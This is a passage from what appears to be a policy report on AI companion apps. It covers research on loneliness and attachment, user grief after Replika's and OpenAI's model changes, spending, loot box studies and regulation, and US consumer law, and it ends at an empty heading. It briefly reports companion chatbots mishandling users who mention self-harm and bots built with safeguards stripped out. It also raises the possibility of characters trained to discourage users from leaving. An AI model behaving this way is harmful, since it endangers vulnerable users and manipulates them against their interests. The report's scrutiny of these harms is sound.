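Other results are less encouraging. De Freitas describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which casts some doubt on the claim that companion apps are inherently addictive. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

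For a few people, the benefit may be much larger than the average. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. We can't know what would have happened to them without the app, and a survey of current users misses anyone who left because it made things worse. But their reports are hard to dismiss, because the question they were answering didn't ask about suicide.

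### Why surveys of heavy users can't settle the matter

Among the Replika students, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. This difference doesn't prove that Replika makes people lonely, as an invented example shows.

A survey can make a helpful companion app look harmful if lonely people are more likely to use it. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and half of them try the app, along with a tenth of the other 800. Of the app's 180 users, 100 are lonely, or 56%, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users, or 12%. This difference exists even if the app hasn't affected anyone. If the app then cures 20 users of their loneliness, 44% of its users are still lonely, which is well above the rate among non-users.

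The same numbers also fit the opposite explanation, that the app makes people lonely by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Both could also happen to the same person. A man might start talking to a character because he is lonely, see less of his friends as a result, and then need the character more. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single survey.

Following people over time helps, but less than one might hope. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of companion app users with published details. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

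The links are small. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact. On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, that would be about two points.

The direction of the effect is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell. Their later figures for chatbot use and well-being come from that same survey. Someone who lost a partner between the surveys might stay home, talk to a character more and feel worse without the app causing any of it. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the survey site, and heavy users were less likely to return than others.

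One result in the study casts doubt on the theory that attachment keeps customers. A quarter of the people who returned had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used Character.AI most intensively were more likely to have continued, but those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to have done so than anyone else. Companionship is a looser category than attachment, so the result doesn't disprove the theory, but the theory shouldn't be taken for granted.

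Researchers would learn more about how attachment affects users by paying a random group of heavy users to stay off companion apps for a month than by running another survey. But an ethics board might hesitate to approve this, because companies have cut users off from their characters several times, and some of those users became very distressed.

### When the company changes or removes the character

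On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It tightened its age checks and, for users everywhere, removed erotic role-play, a feature it had sold to subscribers. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that companions that had returned their users' advances now answered "let's change the subject", and that users didn't know why or how long this would last. Many described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had joined before February 1 have their old companions back.

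De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums and used software to classify their tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterward, and positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. No similar shift occurred at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update that June.

This is better evidence of cause than most surveys, because users did not choose when the change came. It is weaker as a measure of harm, because unhappy people post more, the software measured the wording of posts rather than users' health, and all of the posts came from 3,784 people.

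To find out whether people were grieving or merely annoyed, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favorite app. But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product on the list, rating it 64 out of 100, compared with 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. The company's chief executive helped post the survey on official forums, so the sample probably overrepresents devoted users, who are also the ones a company could hurt most.

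The change altered the behavior of every user's partner at once and without warning. Users couldn't keep the old version because it ran on the company's servers, and a $299.99 lifetime subscription gave them no say. The company also decided who could have their companion back. A business with that much control could charge users to restore a familiar personality. There is no sign that Replika's maker planned to do this, but if it had charged, users who had already paid would have had little choice but to pay again or grieve.

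OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 caused similar distress. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, quotes one user who wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." According to De Freitas, a comparison of Reddit posts after the two changes found stronger signs of loss among Replika users. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

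Governments can cause the same harm. In July 2026, new Chinese rules on emotional manipulation and overreliance took effect, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services to comply. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. Some users uploaded their chat histories to other apps, hoping to bring their partners back.

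Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed by a companion if they are worse off than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Li may be worse off only by the second comparison, since the company could have provided advance notice, a last conversation or a copy of the character at little cost. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how relationships with companions end, found no platform that had built in a deliberate ending.

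### What users spend

No public data show how spending is distributed among users of companion apps, or which users spend the most. The available figures describe companies. Appfigures estimated that only about 33 companion apps had ever taken in more than $1 million by mid-2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, but this doesn't show whether the money came mainly from a few users.

Evidence of large individual spending is also thin. *AI Companion Apps Face Scrutiny as Users Report Emotional Dependency* (Adler, 2026) summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times investigation of companion apps and mentions "significant spending" but gives no amounts. The only user it quotes was talking about heartbreak, not spending.

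A flat subscription limits how much an attached user can spend. Replika's costs $19.99 a month, or about $240 a year, according to De Freitas and colleagues. That is a lot for someone on a low income, but talking more doesn't raise the bill. Spending on in-app currency and card draws has no such limit. Talkie and Xingye sell both, and MiniMax's accounts allow a rough upper bound on heavy spending there. Top-ups brought in $0.96 million in the first nine months of 2025, so at most about 960 of the 1.39 million paying users could have spent $1,000 each. Some people may have spent ruinous sums on these apps, but not many. The bound doesn't apply to other apps, and romantic and adult ones may have very different customers.

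Small developers also seem to find it hard to turn attachment into money. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026) profiled Noé Campo, who built the companion site Seewa AI alone in three weeks. Campo allows ten free messages a day and lets users design a character before revealing that they must pay to create it. If someone stops replying for several days, the site emails them a line based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. At its prices of $12.49 and $24.99, that means between four and eight subscribers.

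Complaints are easy to find, but most aren't about charges. Chinese users complained in large numbers about losing their partners, and the Replika posts discussed subscriptions alongside feelings and the missing feature. There are no public figures on how many users ask for refunds or get them. A regulator could obtain those figures, and each user's spending, from a company's payment records. Until one does, claims that companion apps get most of their revenue from a few big spenders are guesses.

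### Five kinds of harm

Some of these harms follow closely from how the apps make money, while others would remain if the apps were free.

| Harm | Strength of the evidence | Link to the revenue model |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Weak. A few reports, no data on individual spending | Direct, since the user's loss is the company's income |
| Time | Good evidence that some people use the apps for hours a day, little on how many regret it | Direct where ads earn more than computing costs, weak or reversed under a flat subscription |
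| Distress | Good for grief after a sudden change, moderate for mild sadness at parting | Mixed. Attachment helps to sell renewals, but removing a character usually loses customers |
| Displaced relationships | Weak. Small correlations, and no average effect of a warm chatbot after four weeks | Indirect, mainly through time |
| Danger to life | Grave individual cases, but no reliable rate | Mostly indirect, through what a company spends on safety |

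The top 1% of users on the companion platform OpenCharacter accounted for only about 7% of the time spent there, based on figures from its builder, Minh Luong. Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform and the top 1% spent three to four hours. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a study of traffic to companion sites, puts the average session at 3.5 minutes. A survey by the Autonomy Institute found that 17% of Britons aged 18 to 24 had felt dependent on an AI companion, though people who feel dependent do not necessarily regret the time they spent.

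Displacement of human relationships is hard to measure because a person can prefer a chatbot on one occasion without losing a friend. In a British survey of 750 people reported by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), one in 50 said they had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. In an American survey that De Freitas cites, a third of teenagers had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. Some of those conversations may not have replaced one with a person, since they could have taken place in the middle of the night or concerned something the teenager would otherwise have told nobody.

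The table doesn't include the loss of privacy. People who trust a character tell it secrets, and the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial made participants slightly more comfortable doing so. Seewa AI told its users that their conversations were encrypted and would stay between them and their companion, but Campo could read every conversation.

**Danger to life** is the gravest harm and the hardest to trace to a business model. Several families have sued over deaths, and lawyers at Tech Justice Law told the Bureau that they had heard from hundreds of people about chatbot harms, including self-harm and delusions. Estimating the risk from such reports would also require knowing how many vulnerable people use chatbots safely or are helped by them. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps responded badly to users who mentioned depression or self-harm.

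A free chatbot run by a charity could fail in the same way if it used the same model. Another law firm told the Bureau that it represents about 50 people over harms it attributes to ChatGPT, a general assistant. Luong let users connect open models that had their safety training removed. A researcher who has studied harmful chatbots told the Bureau that hobbyists now teach each other to build bots without safeguards, which can be dangerous even if nobody makes money from them.

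Commercial pressure can still make such failures more likely. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app with his wife, said stronger age checks would only drive users away. The couple read the flagged conversations themselves. A company may also keep a person in crisis chatting when they ought to make a phone call. No published study has tested whether apps that push harder for engagement handle crises worse.

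## Loot boxes: the evidence and what regulation achieved

Video game companies sold random rewards in loot boxes long before Linky and Talkie offered card draws. Governments have responded with gambling law, compulsory disclosure of odds, industry codes and consumer lawsuits, and researchers have checked how many games complied. Companion apps have no comparable record, so loot boxes are the closest precedent for regulating these apps.

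Xiao and Park (2025) report in *Better than industry self-regulation* that 80 to 90% of popular mobile games contain paid loot boxes, and that more than 20% of teenagers in government surveys in Western Europe had spent money on them.

### What a draw costs

A player usually buys in-app currency with real money and spends it to open a loot box. The company's software picks a reward at random and reveals it with an animation. The best items have the lowest odds, and most boxes contain something common.

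Take the earlier example of a card with a 1% chance of appearing and a price of 50 cents a draw. Each draw fails 99% of the time, so

*chance of still not having the card after n draws = 0.99ⁿ*

This gives the earlier figure of 37% after 100 draws. The average cost is $50 because getting the card takes an average of 100 draws (1/0.01) at 50 cents each, but individual players' costs vary widely. Half of players have the card by the 69th draw, for $34.50 or less, while one in a hundred still lacks it after 460 draws and $230. Failed draws don't improve the odds of later ones, so someone who has already spent $100 without getting the card should expect to spend another $50, the same as a beginner.

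Many companies soften this with a guaranteed prize, which players call "pity" and South Korean regulators call a ceiling. Encyclopedia of Ludic Terms' *Loot boxes* describes a common version, in which the odds rise with each purchase until the player gets a rare reward and then reset. The simplest version keeps the odds at 1% and makes draw *N* a certain win. The average then falls to

*average number of draws = (1 − 0.99ᴺ)/0.01*

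| | No guarantee | Guaranteed by draw 200 | Guaranteed by draw 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of draws | 100 | 87 | 63 |
| Average cost | $50 | $43 | $32 |
| Most a player can pay for the card | No limit | $100 | $50 |
| Players who pay that maximum | None | 14% | 37% |

A guarantee protects players from the worst luck, but it also gives someone who meant to stop a good reason to continue. After 80 failed draws, a player with a guarantee at 100 can expect to spend about $9 more to get the prize. Without the guarantee, the expected cost would still be $50.

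The company can also lower the odds when it adds a guarantee. If the chance per draw is 0.3% and the hundredth draw always wins, three quarters of players pay the full $50. The card then has close to a fixed price, but players have to work it out themselves.

### The link with problem gambling

*Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Problem gambling severity accounted for 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending, compared with 0.4% for spending on other in-game items. Many of the gamers knew the study was about loot boxes when they chose to take part, which could have skewed the result. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) surveyed 1,172 gamers who didn't know the study was about loot boxes, and the figure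 was almost the same, at 5.1%.

Later research has confirmed the link many times. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that puts the correlation between loot box spending and gambling symptoms at 0.26. If we split players into a heavier-spending half and a lighter-spending half, roughly 58% of the heavier spenders would be in the half with more gambling symptoms, against 42% of the lighter spenders. The link is modest, and plenty of people who buy a lot of loot boxes have no gambling problem.

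The link between loot box spending and problem gambling seems to be stronger among young people. *Adolescents and loot boxes* surveyed 16- to 18-year-olds and found that loot box spending accounted for 12% of the variation in problem gambling scores. Those who had paid for loot boxes in the previous month scored more than twice as high as those who hadn't.

None of these surveys can establish what causes the link between loot boxes and problem gambling. Loot boxes might make players want to gamble. People who already gamble too much might seek out loot boxes because they feel familiar. Such people might also overspend on everything in a game, whether or not chance is involved. *Beyond loot boxes* adds the possibility that some third factor leads people both to gamble and to spend money in games.

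The idea that problem gamblers overspend on everything looks weakest. It doesn't explain why the link with other purchases was so much smaller, and it gives no reason to expect their spending to change if a game stopped selling random rewards. The game *Heroes of the Storm* did stop, and *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compares what players spent before and after. Problem gamblers cut their spending, and those with worse problems cut it more. But in some analyses the main result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, low-risk gamblers appeared to spend less too.

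Researchers have followed players over time to see whether loot box spending or gambling comes first. Palmer and colleagues recruited gamers aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia and questioned them again six months later. Among those who weren't gambling at the start, higher loot box spending predicted higher gambling spending later. It also predicted who would start gambling, while spending on ordinary in-game items did not. Palmer and colleagues cite a Spanish study that found a similar pattern in adolescents.

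The Canadian study is small, however. After the researchers removed unreliable responses, they had 83 non-gamblers, of whom 54 answered the second survey. At least 35 of the 83 had gambled before, so some of the "new" gamblers were returning to it. The analysis of who started gambling also built in estimates from the team's earlier, larger study, so its result isn't fully independent confirmation.

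Even a large study of this kind would leave a problem, because people with a taste for risk will usually come across loot boxes before gambling, even if loot boxes have no effect on later gambling. British Columbia doesn't let people gamble until they are 19, but a 12-year-old can open a loot box. *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?*, published in October 2026, still describes the evidence that players migrate from loot boxes to gambling as "emerging".

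Studies of loot box spending and wellbeing have produced conflicting results. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (2022) reports its main finding in its title. But raw spending may not identify the people who suffer most, since $50 matters more to someone with $100 to spare each month than to someone with $1,000. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* reanalyzed earlier data, measuring spending relative to disposable income, and found a link with distress. It is again unclear whether the spending caused the distress.

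Regulators don't need to establish the cause before acting, because under most of these explanations companies are taking money from people with gambling problems. But the right remedy depends on the cause. If loot boxes create new gamblers, the priority is to keep young people away from loot boxes, whereas a spending limit would do more good if they mainly attract people who already have a gambling problem.

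### Who pays

In *What Makes Players Pay?*, Amano and Simonov (2024) used complete records for 2.5 million players of a free mobile puzzle game, where they draw characters at random and use them to get through increasingly hard stages. Draws supplied 96% of the game's revenue, and 1.5% of players supplied 90% of all revenue. Nobody has published comparable data for a companion app.

The two economists wanted to know whether these heavy spenders, whom the industry calls whales, bought draws to do better in the game or because they enjoyed drawing. They could test this because draws are random, so two similar players can make the same number of draws and get very different characters. After getting a good character, ordinary players went back to the game and played much more, while heavy spenders who already had a strong collection hardly changed their behavior.

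Using a model based on these patterns, Amano and Simonov estimate that ordinary players get almost 90% of the value of draws from help with the game, while heavy spenders get 97% from the draw itself.

That last figure may include more than the thrill of the draw. The model measures how much a character improves the player's chances of winning, but it would probably count other reasons for wanting the character as part of the draw's value. A player who loves a character's looks or wants to complete a set could therefore look like someone who loves to gamble. The same problem would arise with Linky or Talkie, where people may want a card because of the character on it.

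Amano and Simonov also simulated two policies. A ban on loot boxes, with no other change to the game, reduced ordinary players' enjoyment by about 25%. A cap on spending preserved most of the practical benefit of draws while preventing the company from profiting from overspenders. They prefer the cap. However, a company that faced a real ban would probably redesign its game, which would make the ban less harmful to players than the simulation suggests.

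*Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had spent money in games over the past year. The top tenth of these buyers accounted for 61% of the spending, and their families were no better off than those of the other buyers. About 14% of these heavy spenders showed signs of gaming disorder, compared with 4% of the other buyers. The figures cover every kind of in-game purchase, so they suggest that removing random rewards would not by itself end heavy spending.

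### Treating loot boxes as gambling

Belgium took the strictest approach. In 2018, its gambling regulator announced that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened sellers with prosecution. Meschik and colleagues give the maximum fine as €800,000.

*The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* (Xiao, 2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 were still selling loot boxes. Studies of other Western countries, which had no ban, have found rates of about 80%, so the ban had no visible effect on the highest-earning games. The study doesn't cover consoles or computers, where a few large publishers may have been easier to police.

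The regulator lacked the resources to enforce its position, and Belgium's justice minister publicly accepted Xiao's findings. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* describes later developments and how officials responded to this research. In December 2024, the regulator admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that a ban was "not desirable", though it still wanted measures to protect players. The next month, a court in Antwerp held in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. It also referred the case to the European Union's Court of Justice for guidance, but the parties settled and the referral lapsed.

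An unenforced ban can be worse than no ban because, as Xiao and Park warn, parents who believe the law protects their children may become less careful.

According to TechRaptor's *New Report Says Belgium's Loot Box Law Is Not Being Enforced*, Xiao concluded that a country can't practically eliminate loot boxes and recommended less restrictive rules. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Belgium's experience shows that a ban fails when a regulator threatens hundreds of developers and then does little, but not what would happen if a regulator acted against the app stores, which can remove a game from a whole country. The Antwerp case points toward action against app stores, since the defendant was Apple.

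The Dutch gambling regulator concentrated on one company, Electronic Arts, which sells packs of random players in its *FIFA* football games. It imposed a €10 million penalty, and a lower court agreed that the packs were gambling. In 2022, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned that decision. Amano and Simonov quote the court's reasoning that people get and use the vast majority of packs to play the game, so the packs are not a separate game of chance and don't need a gambling license.

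The court considered what most packs are used for. It might have reached a different answer if it had considered where most of the money comes from, because the biggest spenders in the puzzle game Amano and Simonov studied valued the draw itself far more than the usefulness of the prize in play. That was a single-player game, not *FIFA*, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a legal test based on the typical purchase will tend to miss a harm that falls on a few unusual customers.

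Neighboring countries have reached opposite conclusions about very similar loot boxes. Meschik and colleagues report that Austrian players have won three court rulings on the grounds that loot boxes are unlicensed gambling. The Netherlands lost its case against Electronic Arts and is now planning a new ban modeled on Belgium's.

### Protecting minors through age ratings

Brazil's Law 15.211 of 2025, which took effect in March 2026, bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at children and teenagers or that they are likely to use. A game's age rating helps determine whether the ban applies. Adults can still buy loot boxes, but a company can also keep them in its game by accepting an adult rating. The law will work only if ratings are accurate and children can't easily get around them.

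Xiao and Park cite a study in which over 90% of mobile games with loot boxes were rated suitable for children aged 12 and up. PEGI, Europe's age-rating body, found loot boxes in only 2 to 3% of console and computer games, while independent researchers found them in 36% of the most-played games on Steam, a large computer game store. Both counts may be right, because popular games are more likely to contain loot boxes. But a parent who relied on PEGI's figure would still be misled about what children actually play.

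Warning labels are also sometimes missing. Google's app store lets companies state that a game sells random items. Two academics, Xiao and Park, found 31 games in South Korea that sold them without saying so. When they reported this, the country's ratings body checked the games, confirmed the finding for all but one, which it couldn't examine, and promised to seek the missing labels. A system that relies on companies' own descriptions evidently needs someone to check them.

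### Publishing the odds

The most common compromise is to allow loot boxes but require companies to publish the probability of each reward. China has required this since 2017, Taiwan since 2023 and South Korea since March 2024. In Britain, the requirement comes from the industry's own rules. The European Commission and the Dutch and Italian consumer regulators interpret general consumer law as already requiring it.

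Xiao and several colleagues have checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in four countries by similar methods.

| Country | Basis of the requirement | Games with loot boxes that disclosed odds |
|---|---|---|
| China | Specific law | 95.6% in 2020, 96.9% in 2024 |
| South Korea | Specific law | 84.4% in 2024 |
| Britain | Industry rules | 64.0% in 2021 |
| Netherlands | General consumer law | 34.9% in 2024 |

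A specific law seems to work better than industry promises, but a general duty that companies have to infer from consumer law appears to be easy to ignore. The Dutch disclosure rate is the lowest in the table, even though Dutch regulators say that disclosure is a legal duty. This is partly because nearly a quarter of top Dutch games were casino-style games, which rarely disclosed odds. Without them, the Dutch rate rises to 48.4%, which is still below Britain's. The British figure is five years old, and the South Korean researchers began collecting data on the day the law took effect, so both rates may have changed.

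Disclosure can also be nearly useless to the player. In South Korea, 76 of 90 games with loot boxes published odds, but only 31 displayed them on the purchase page or behind a button that mentioned probabilities. Most commonly, the odds were behind a small question mark or similar symbol. In one game, players had to leave the shop and go through two other menus to find them, and in another the link was broken. Of the 47 games that mentioned a guaranteed prize, only 12 listed every item that prize could be and the odds of each, as the official guidance requires.

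Even these figures overstate compliance, because the researchers played each game for no more than an hour and judged only the first loot box they found. More thorough studies in China and Britain found that games often published odds for their main loot boxes but not for less prominent ones.

The published odds may also be false. In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon, one of the country's largest game companies, 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million) for deliberately publishing incorrect odds in *Maple Story*. The evidence came from internal company documents, and players would have struggled to prove the deception themselves. If an item advertised at 1% per draw really had a 0.5% chance, the share of players without it after 100 draws would rise from 37% to 61%, but a single player without it couldn't tell which odds applied.

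For years before the law, South Korea's games industry ran its own disclosure scheme and reported that more than 90% of games complied. Its main sanction was a monthly list of offenders, on which *Dota 2* appeared for over five years without complying. The new law is stronger but still lenient. A company commits an offense only if it disobeys a minister's order to correct a missing disclosure. It then faces a fine of up to about $14,500, although the law also allows prison terms of up to two years. Xiao and Park point out that the fine is trivial for a business whose individual games can earn billions of dollars. The consumer protection authority imposed the much larger penalty on Nexon.

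Even when companies comply, it is unclear how much disclosure helps. Xiao and Park describe a survey of Chinese players who had seen the odds. About 20% said they spent less as a result, about 10% said they spent more, and most reported no change. The players who spent more may have learned that their chances were better than they had thought, so their response doesn't necessarily mean disclosure failed. The survey relied on self-reports, and no government tested the policy before adopting it.

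Disclosing odds may change behavior so little because buyers still have to work out the likely cost themselves. "1%" is accurate, but a person who wants the card needs to know that it will cost $50 on average and could easily cost $100. Xiao and Park found no published research on whether players understand the odds, and children are less likely than adults to do the arithmetic.

### The Genshin Impact settlement

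No US federal law deals specifically with loot boxes. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, used general consumer law against Cognosphere, the maker of the popular free game *Genshin Impact*. Cognosphere does business as HoYoverse.

The FTC alleged that HoYoverse had misled players about their chances of getting the game's most desirable heroes and how much they would need to spend. To open a loot box, players had to buy one virtual currency with real money and exchange it more than once, at awkward rates that made the cost hard to follow. Advertisements in the game and videos by paid influencers made the featured heroes seem easier to win than they were. Some children had spent hundreds or thousands of dollars. The complaint also said the company had collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

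HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million and to change how it sells loot boxes:

- Children under 16 need a parent's express consent to buy them.
- Players must be able to buy them directly with real money, not only with virtual currency.
- The company must publish the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies.
- It may not misrepresent odds, prices or features.

Hoyoverse also had to delete data it had collected from children under 13 unless their parents agreed to let the company keep it. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Hoyoverse agrees to $20 million settlement with FTC over loot boxes*, the company said it would introduce age checks and parental consent for children and young teenagers.

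The direct price is the most useful of these terms for adults, because it removes some confusion that published odds do not. But the settlement doesn't limit spending, and the listed terms don't require the company to state what a particular hero is likely to cost. The settlement also binds only one company, and Xiao and Park describe it as the only American enforcement of its kind at the time.

All five commissioners voted to send the case to court, but two, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented on three of the five counts. Ferguson became the agency's chair later that month. Because the company settled, no judge had to decide whether the FTC's legal theories were sound, and another company could still contest them.

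### New York against Valve

New York returned to gambling law in February 2026, when its attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve over random items in *Counter-Strike 2*, *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. AP's *New York sues Counter-Strike game developer saying 'loot boxes' promote gambling* describes a spinning wheel in *Counter-Strike* that James says resembles a slot machine. Courthouse News' *New York accuses gaming giant Valve of getting kids hooked on gambling* reports that the state is seeking full restitution for players who lost money.

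In May, Valve asked Justice Nancy Bannon to dismiss the case. PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that the state's definition of gambling would also cover packs of baseball cards and surprise toys in cereal boxes. This is a serious objection to a broad definition, since many harmless products involve chance.

Psychological research gives New York a partial answer. According to *Surprisingly high prevalence rates of severe psychological distress*, the link between spending and problem gambling doesn't appear for collectible card games, whose random packs are less immediately available. A child usually has to go to a shop for another pack of cards, while a player can open another loot box within seconds. The law may not recognize that difference, even if it matters to buyers.

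Players can also sell some of Valve's items for real money, which makes the items look more like winnings. A victory for New York might therefore matter little for cards that users can't sell. Valve faces a class action in federal court in Washington State as well. *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes*, a commentary from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that the two cases could clarify whether such sales count as gambling. News reports so far record no decision on that question in either case.

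### How far the comparison with companion apps goes

Random cards sold in a companion app work like loot boxes. The user pays, chance decides the result, and the app can immediately offer another draw. Published odds, prices in real money, parental consent and spending limits would work the same way as in a game. The main difference is that the user may be attached to the character on the card, and nobody has measured how that affects spending.

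Some writers extend the comparison to conversation itself. A character's replies are unpredictable and a few are wonderful, so users may keep typing in hope of another good one, much as a gambler keeps playing a slot machine. The comparison has some merit, since Meschik and colleagues identify how quickly rewards can follow one another as a major predictor of addictive behavior, and a chatbot answers within seconds.

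Unlike a paid loot box, a reply under a flat subscription involves no separate stake. Gamblers often keep betting to recover their losses, but a user who gets a dull reply has wasted only a little time and has no money to win back. The reply is also not a distinct prize, and the company has no fixed list of outcomes whose odds it could publish, because the model writes each reply as it goes. Unpredictability alone doesn't make something a loot box, since most of social life, including conversation with friends, is unpredictable too.

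Paid extras partly resemble loot boxes. A user who spends coins on an AI-generated picture of a character doesn't know how it will turn out, and could spend a lot trying to get the perfect one. But the same is true of a designer who pays for image software. A company could remove most of the resemblance to loot boxes by letting users retry a bad picture for free.

Researchers could test the wider comparison with slot machines by surveying companion app users as Zendle and Cairns surveyed gamers. If problem gambling correlated with spending on card draws but not with hours of chat, lawmakers would have good reason to apply loot box rules only to the draws. If it also correlated with hours of chat under a flat subscription, the slot machine comparison would deserve more attention.

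For now, a companion company could escape many existing rules because of how those rules define what they cover. South Korea's disclosure duty is part of a law on games and covers random "game items". MiniMax calls Talkie an entertainment platform, and a court would have to decide whether a card showing an AI character counts as a game item. South Korea also exempts companies with average annual revenue below about $72,000. In the Appfigures data cited earlier, the 300 or so companion apps outside the top tenth earned an average of about $30,000 each in half a year, so a typical small developer could fall below the threshold.

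A narrow definition also lets companies replace loot boxes with practices the definition doesn't cover. Meschik and colleagues note that *Brawl Stars* and *Overwatch 2* no longer sell loot boxes but still use other dark patterns. If Linky had to remove its card draws, it could sell the same cards at a high fixed price, or put them behind a relationship level that takes weeks of daily use to reach. A spending cap is harder to avoid this way, because it applies whether or not a purchase involves chance.

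Disclosure is even less useful when a companion app's problem isn't a random draw. A player who learns a loot box's odds can at least calculate a cost, but nobody can tell a user how likely a character is to leave them lonelier in a year. Many of the users researchers have interviewed already know that the character is a program, so disclosing this would tell them nothing new. Information about money is more promising, since an app could show users what they have spent this month in real currency.

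Enforcement would be harder for companion apps than it was for games. Belgium's regulator could not keep loot boxes out of the country's best-selling games, and companion apps are numerous, often tiny and easy to relaunch under another name. Anyone can open an app and check whether it displays the odds of a card draw. But to find out whether those odds are true, or whether a company trained its characters to discourage users from leaving, an authority would need the legal power to obtain the company's internal documents, which South Korea's authority used against Nexon.

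## Dark-pattern law and the cases that built it

General consumer law covers nearly every business that sells to the public, unlike loot box laws, which apply only to products that fit their definitions. Most of it predates the smartphone, but regulators in the United States and Europe have used it against confusing purchase buttons, hidden charges and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Several American cases also concern companies that allegedly sold a service by making customers think someone was interested in them.

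### Unfair and deceptive practices in US law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans both unfair and deceptive practices, and each has its own test. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

According to an FTC history of the unfairness power, the agency alarmed Congress by using it in the 1970s against perceived violations of public policy. The FTC adopted the present test for unfairness in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994.

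In its 1980 statement, the FTC explains that injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that a small loss to many people can be enough. Emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", though a footnote allows for exceptions in extreme cases where tangible injury is also clear. The agency expects people to protect themselves by shopping around, so it steps in only when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. In one example, a firm took apart customers' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy something.

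The statement also cites a case about selling companionship. *Arthur Murray Studio of Washington, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Bell, 1972) describes dance studios that promised customers social status and company, then wore them down with relays of salespeople, while managers secretly listened to some of them. Many customers ended up in tears, and one 69-year-old widow signed seven contracts in a year, for $17,820.

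The studios offered activities and companionship to lonely people, and the court accepted that many customers were satisfied. It still upheld an order that stopped the studios from signing anyone up for more than $1,500 at a time, rejecting their argument that a seven-day right to cancel made the cap unnecessary. So a company can break the law through emotional pressure even when its service is real and sometimes welcome, and a spending cap can be a lawful remedy. But these customers faced far more pressure than a sad message on a phone creates, the studios had also used trick advertisements, and the court ruled before the present unfairness test existed.

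A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller intended to mislead. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. Puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, is allowed.

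The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), passed in 2010, is especially useful because it allows both fines and refunds. It covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to the next charge, such as automatically renewing subscriptions. The seller must disclose all material terms before taking billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

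### The European tests

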